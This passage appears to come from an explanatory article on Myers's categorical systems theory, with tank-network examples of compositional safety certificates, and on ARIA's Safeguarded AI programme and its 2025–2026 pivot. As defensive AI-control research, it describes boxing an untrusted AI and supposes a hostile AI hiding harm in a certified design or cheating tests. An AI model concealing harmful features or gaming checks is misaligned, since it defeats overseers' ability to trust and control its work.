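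The composition rule proves that every component keeps its own safety property, but nothing more about the internal states. For the tanks, this means both levels stay at or below 10. The certificates don't guarantee that the two levels stay within 3 litres of each other, because levels of 10 and 0 satisfy both certificates. The rule also takes the assumptions and guarantees as given, so someone has to find ones that fit together.

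### Differential equations

For systems that change continuously, engineers often want to know whether a system returns to rest after a disturbance. Let x be the amount by which a tank's level exceeds its resting level, and let a be the extra inflow. If water leaves at half the level per minute, then

dx/dt = a − x/2

The property to prove is input-to-state stability: a small disturbance causes only a small departure from rest, and the departure dies away once the disturbance stops. One can prove it without solving the equation by finding a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity φ that is zero at rest and positive elsewhere, and that satisfies

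dφ/dt ≤ α(a) − κ(φ)

where α measures the size of the disturbance and κ(φ) grows with φ. For the tank, φ = x² works:

dφ/dt = 2ax − x² ≤ 2a² − x²/2

The inequality holds because 2ax is never more than 2a² + x²/2. φ shrinks to zero when there is no disturbance, and under a constant disturbance a it shrinks whenever x is more than 2a from rest.

Capucci and Myers treated this as a certificate in which numbers replace true and false, and "at least as large as" replaces "implies". The function φ takes the place of the safety condition and α takes the place of the assumption. Coupling then requires more care than before. If tank 1 flows into tank 2, the extra inflow to tank 2 is x₁/2, and the same calculation gives

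d(x₂²)/dt ≤ x₁²/2 − x₂²/2

The natural certificate for the pair is the sum of the two Lyapunov functions, but adding the inequalities gives

d(x₁² + x₂²)/dt ≤ 2a² − x₂²/2

The term in x₁ has cancelled. The disturbance that tank 1 passes on has used up all of tank 1's own decay, so this inequality does not show that tank 1 returns to rest. Giving tank 1 twice the weight solves the problem:

d(2x₁² + x₂²)/dt ≤ 4a² − x₁²/2 − x₂²/2

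Capucci and Myers track such losses with a function they call the slack. After composing certified systems, one must check separately that enough decay is left. They also had to construct this case by hand, because their general method for producing certified machines does not cover it.

In the wider theory, steady states and trajectories are maps out of simple systems. Myers (2025), in *Double categorical right modules as the algebra of coupled dynamical systems*, described Lyapunov functions as maps into simple systems. If safety properties and behaviours are both maps, the same theorems about coupling may apply to both.

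The certificates for discrete machines cover only properties of the form "a safe state leads to a safe state". They cannot express a requirement such as "every alarm is eventually followed by a shutdown", which concerns a whole history. Capucci and Myers plan to handle such requirements by coupling the system to an automaton that tracks the requirement, then finding a Lyapunov-like function for the two together. Their paper provides the algebra but leaves implementation to later work, so it does not measure how much time the method would save on a real verification problem.

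Most of the work that extends the framework comes from Myers's own collaborators. Examples include the clocks of Lynch and colleagues and Capucci's *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025), which gives a general account of behaviours as maps. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025), which follows the approach of joining systems end to end, cites both the 2020 paper and the book.

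## The work for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI aimed to have AI systems supply certificates like the ones for the tanks. David Dalrymple, the software engineer who devised the programme and directed it until 2026, wanted to get useful work from an AI that nobody has reason to trust. The AI would work in a sealed environment, and none of its designs would leave without a proof of safety. Baez compared this to a genie in a box, where Dalrymple was designing the box and leaving the genie to others.

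### The original plan

Ink & Switch, a research lab that hosts the programme's notebook, lists three ingredients: a world model that predicts the consequences of an action, an explicit specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that establishes whether a system meets the specification.

Suppose a water company wants software to control the pumps in a network of tanks. The world model describes the tanks, the pipes, the rainfall and the demand for water. The specification might require that the chance of an overflow in any year stays below 1%. The AI then designs a controller and writes a proof certificate that a fairly simple program can check. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For example, a Lyapunov function for a large network could be very hard to find, but the checker only has to confirm that it satisfies an inequality. The company would have to trust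 the checker, the world model and the specification, but not the AI.

A hostile AI might still meet the specification and hide something harmful in the design. Dalrymple described a remedy in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The specification would include a long list of tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape or the most uniform curvature, so that only one design was best. The AI would have to prove that its answer was that design, which would leave it no freedom to add anything. Dalrymple estimated that tasks that could be specified this tightly produce 5 to 12% of GDP.

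The water network also shows why the programme needed a common language. Water levels change continuously, a valve is either open or shut, rain is random, and the controller may contain a neural network. Engineers use a different kind of model for each of these, but a proof about overflows has to cover all of them at once. ARIA wanted an underlying language in which people could express and combine these specialised models. It decided against choosing one existing kind of model because that would limit in advance what the programme could verify. ARIA compared this ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of SQL databases.

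The language must also handle probabilities that nobody knows exactly. For example, if dangerous storms come in between 0.5% and 2.5% of years, and half of them cause an overflow, the yearly risk is between 0.25% and 1.25%. This network fails a limit of 1%, even though the midpoint is 0.75%, because a certificate has to cover the worst case.

### Interest before the funding

Dalrymple had recommended Myers's theory for AI safety before the programme existed. In *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*, published on 19 December, Nardo (2022) proposed combining many partial safety methods, such as running an AI on an isolated machine and penalising it for large effects on its surroundings. Each method would have stated inputs and outputs, and lenses would describe how to wire the methods together. The guarantees of the combination would follow from those of its parts. Nardo planned next to summarise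 Myers's book on categorical systems theory.

Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, gave the idea "strong support" in a comment probably written soon after the post. He suggested combining the components in a double-categorical systems theory "such as David Jaz Myers'". In a second comment he added that the theory should help model the world, because an AI's surroundings mostly consist of things with their own states that interact locally.

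ARIA published its first thesis for the programme in early 2024, about a year later. The comments show that the programme's future director already knew the theory and wanted to use it, though they don't establish why ARIA chose to fund Myers.

ARIA's project is closer to the second comment than to the first. Other readers of *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* objected that most safety methods fail in the same hard cases, so combining them helps little. One wrote that nobody builds a fusion reactor by adding up the features of twenty designs that don't work. Better wiring diagrams would not answer this objection, and the composition rule for certificates also works only if each component already has a certificate.

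### The project and its team

ARIA funded the work as "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI". Baez (2025) reports in *Category Theorists in AI* that Libkind, Lynch and Myers wrote the proposal. The original team also included Spivak and James Fairbanks of the University of Florida.

Apart from the shared model of an AI system's surroundings, the project had three stated aims. The first was to add formal verification of safety and reliability to the framework, which the work on assume-guarantee reasoning has begun to do. The second was to develop data formats for storing and operating on models. The third was to verify "model-surrogacy" for systems that mix continuous change with sudden jumps, like a tank with a valve. A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for a detailed one. The substitution rule already applies when the detailed model maps exactly to the simpler one,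 but many useful surrogates are only approximate, and those also require a bound on the error.

Baez wrote in Azimuth that Myers was also supposed to integrate the formalisms from the projects in ARIA's theory area, which Baez thought "would be a huge job". ARIA lists 22 projects in this area, and many of them developed their own formalisms. For instance, Sam Staton's team at Oxford worked on bounds for the probability of unsafe behaviour, and Amar Hadzihasanovic's team in Tallinn worked on Petri nets, which are diagrams of tokens moving between places.

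DOTS is an obvious starting point, since any formalism can be made into a systems theory by answering the same six questions about it. Corfield (2025) listed Moore machines, several types of Petri net and the stock-and-flow diagrams used in business and epidemiology among the systems DOTS can describe, in *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*. But this only puts the formalisms in a common form. To connect a Petri net to a differential equation, someone must still define what passes between them.

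David Corfield, a philosopher with his own project in the programme, put DOTS "at the centre of our approach". He also explained how the theory can be used to find where reasoning part by part fails. The tanks from the previous section give a simple case. Both start empty, and tank 1 flows into tank 2. On its own, each tank can be empty or hold 10 litres, but together they can never reach the state in which tank 1 is empty and tank 2 holds 10 litres. Tank 1's outflow is half its level rounded down, so tank 2 gets water only after tank 1 has held at least 2 litres, and tank 1 then always keeps at least one litre. So one can't find the reachable states of the pair by combining those of the individual tanks. In the double category, this failure appears as a comparison map that is not an equivalence, and Corfield hopes to use such maps to measure how far the behaviour of a whole departs from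 that of its parts.

Sophie Libkind and Myers now jointly lead the entire theory area, according to her profile from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.

### Version control for models

ARIA also asked its theory teams for data structures that work with version control, so that many people can edit a model and keep track of the changes. Lynch had already outlined a plan for an ARIA workshop in December 2023, in *Structured Version Control via Combinatorial Data Structures* (Lynch, 2023). Myers proposed another approach in the Topos Institute's *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (2024). Myers's stated aim was to help people with different expertise build models together. The post closely fits the programme's requirement, but it does not mention ARIA or show that Myers wrote it for the project.

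Git, the usual version-control system for software, treats a text file as a series of lines. In a table with a row for each tank, one person might add a row for a new tank while another adds a column for water temperature. The new column changes every line, so Git reports a conflict over the whole new row, even though the two edits leave only the new tank's temperature undecided.

Myers suggested computing the possible changes to data from the data's type. A change to a pair is a change to each of its components, and a change to a table is similarly built from changes to its entries. Two people's edits to the same file are then two arrows that start at the same point, and a merge is another pair of arrows that completes the square. These changes resemble the identifications in HoTT, except that a change need not be reversible. Narya, an experimental proof assistant, already computes types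 of this kind, called bridge types.

However, when applied to the truth values, the computation gives no change from true to false, so nobody could correct a wrong entry. Nor could anyone add an item to a list. Myers's solution was to write the permitted changes into the definition of the type, though Narya could not yet do this in 2024. He argued that having to do this is an advantage, because the type then shows exactly what can change. For example, one type of text might let people replace characters but keep the length fixed, and another might allow insertions but no deletions.

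The modality "Unlock" permits every change, while "Lock" removes every change except leaving things as they are. Lock is the counterpart of ♭ in Shulman's system. Myers combined Lock with propositions such as "Alice has logged in" to define files that everyone can read but only Alice can edit. This is one of the clearest cases of Myers's work on HoTT contributing to a problem in modelling, although the post presented a research idea, not working software.

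### The pivot of November 2025

ARIA had planned to fund a separate effort to train AI systems to use the programme's tools, but it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought AI companies would soon develop most of the necessary skills anyway. He had come to expect that no applicant would be worth selecting. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the competition to the tooling area, which includes Myers's project. That money also covers software and other research, so Myers's team did not necessarily receive more.

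The programme had concentrated on controlling physical systems, but Dalrymple now wanted its tools to be used for software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well. His main idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness, to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

The theory work narrowed at the same time. Baez reported in November 2025 that "all but a few teams" had lost their place in the main project and could now do whatever they wanted. What remained had three parts:

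- a "categorical core", which is software for programming with the concepts of category theory
- DOTS
- example applications, one of them using coloured Petri nets, in which the tokens carry data.

Baez was watching from outside and apologised in advance for errors. ARIA's list of August 2026 marks 15 of the 22 theory projects as active, including Myers's. This is consistent with Baez's account if most teams kept their grants but no longer had to contribute to the common framework. After the change, Myers had fewer formalisms to integrate, and DOTS became more central.

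In early 2026, ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where it later put £22 million into eight projects. Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director. ARIA announced that the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same.

Ammann's May 2026 thesis gives a second reason for the new direction. The programme had hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its work. Ammann now considered a timely agreement less likely and emphasised making society more resilient. The theory area still has to deliver a reference definition of the modelling languages, with rules for composing models and a library of results about composition. The suggested reading includes the 2026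 paper by Capucci and Myers.

DOTS appealed to the programme mainly because it could combine very different models, but the first applications are mostly software and hardware, where there is less need to model water, weather and control together. ARIA intends to move on to energy, transport and other physical systems as the tools mature, although the programme ends in late 2027.

### The 300-page document

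The theory team's main product is supposed to be a long document, which those involved call a "thesis". Baez said it would be 300 pages long and due in September 2026, and that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others would write it. They had started writing by November 2025. In Kreitzberg's forum thread *Version control and category theory* (2025), Baez mentioned that Myers and Libkind were using Forester, a tool for writing linked mathematical notes. In July 2026 Dalrymple still expected publication in September. No public copy was known as of early December 2026.

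Dalrymple described the world-modelling work in July as "all theory for now", with the first implementation just starting and useful tools due at the end of 2027. The programme has already published some smaller results in its notebook, including a guide to Petri nets with random and continuous behaviour, and alifib, an experimental language and proof assistant in which programs are diagrams. The guide applies the nets to an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory.

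### Should category theorists work on AI?

Baez's reasons for staying out of the programme partly concern Myers's theory. His own work on composing open systems, which he uses in software for epidemiology, helped inspire DOTS. This gave him an example of how mathematics with a purpose he approved of could end up in AI, and he worried about what general mathematics of this kind might do there. He thought that developing it and letting history decide how people use it would mean "wilfully avoiding responsibility". He was undecided between steering applied mathematics toward good uses and avoiding it altogether, but he thought it safer for category theorists to work on Safeguarded AI than to help make AI more powerful.

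Capucci replied that the programme was really "next-gen control theory", and that better control of things like electric grids would do a lot of good. He agreed that category theorists work at a level of abstraction where they can't rule out harmful applications. But he thought withdrawing would waste the privileges and resources society gives them, and that they should instead encourage good applications and be politically active.

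In replying to Baez, Capucci accepts his main premise, so they disagree mostly about what a mathematician should do given the risk. The premise seems correct, because a certificate proves that a system meets its specification regardless of who wrote it or why, and the composition rule would work just as well for a weapon's controller as for a water tank.

The pivot added the more specific risk of improving frontier models' reasoning. Dalrymple said in November 2025 that the open-source tools could help AI companies train their next models in formal reasoning, and called this "a win-win". He argued that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Still, for someone who worries about increasing the power of AI, better reasoning in these models has a drawback as well as a benefit.

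The mathematician Tom Leinster was suspicious of ARIA's management jargon and its apparent links to the military and intelligence services. Corfield answered that in his experience the work had mainly been a chance to discuss ideas with other category theorists, and that he had seen nothing troublesome.

### What proofs can do for alignment

The programme's supporters do not present it as a complete solution to alignment, the problem of giving AI systems good aims. When the forum user Moby-Dick (2026) asked for work on the subject in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, Baez recommended Safeguarded AI but added that it was a way to specify and check an AI's work and "not exactly about" alignment. Dalrymple had accepted in his early forum comments that his plan would "route around the central problem" if that problem is to build an AI that humanity could defer to forever.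 He called the plan a compromise for a world with little time.

By July 2026 Dalrymple had changed his mind about how the compromise could work. Under the original strategy, researchers would develop a safe method for using powerful AI, and then every country and company with enough computing power would agree to follow it. He still believed the first step was technically possible, but he no longer thought the second was politically feasible. He blamed this mainly on China's effort to make its own advanced chip-making equipment, which in his view gave both sides too much reason to keep racing. The tools would also arrive too late, since the strategy needed them already.

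He now expects both rogue and well-aligned AI systems to exist in large numbers. Formal verification would help the aligned ones build reliable software and equipment. It would also help them cooperate against the rogue ones by letting them prove things to one another, such as that an automated factory can make only protective masks and not drones. Proofs now play a smaller part in the argument for safety. In the original plan, they were supposed to make an AI's work safe to use even if its aims were bad. The new plan requires many AI systems to have good aims already, which a proof about a factory or a firewall cannot establish.

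The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised a problem that affects both versions. If people are unsure whether an AI is safe, a proof based on a world model may only move their uncertainty to that model. Dalrymple replied that the best scientific theories are short enough for people to inspect, even if the designs and proofs based on them are far too complicated to follow. He mentioned assume-guarantee reasoning as one way to build such proofs across scales. His reply is fairly convincing for pumps and power grids, whose physics is well understood, but weaker for systems that depend on how people behave, where there is no comparably short and reliable theory.

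These are the views of Myers's colleagues and funders, and Myers may not share them. No public statement by Myers on the risks of AI is known. The Topos Institute's website gives Myers's aim as building "a practical foundation for general systems theory" and for collaborative scientific modelling. The project description applies this aim to the environments of autonomous AI systems, but does not give Myers's opinion of how dangerous such systems are.
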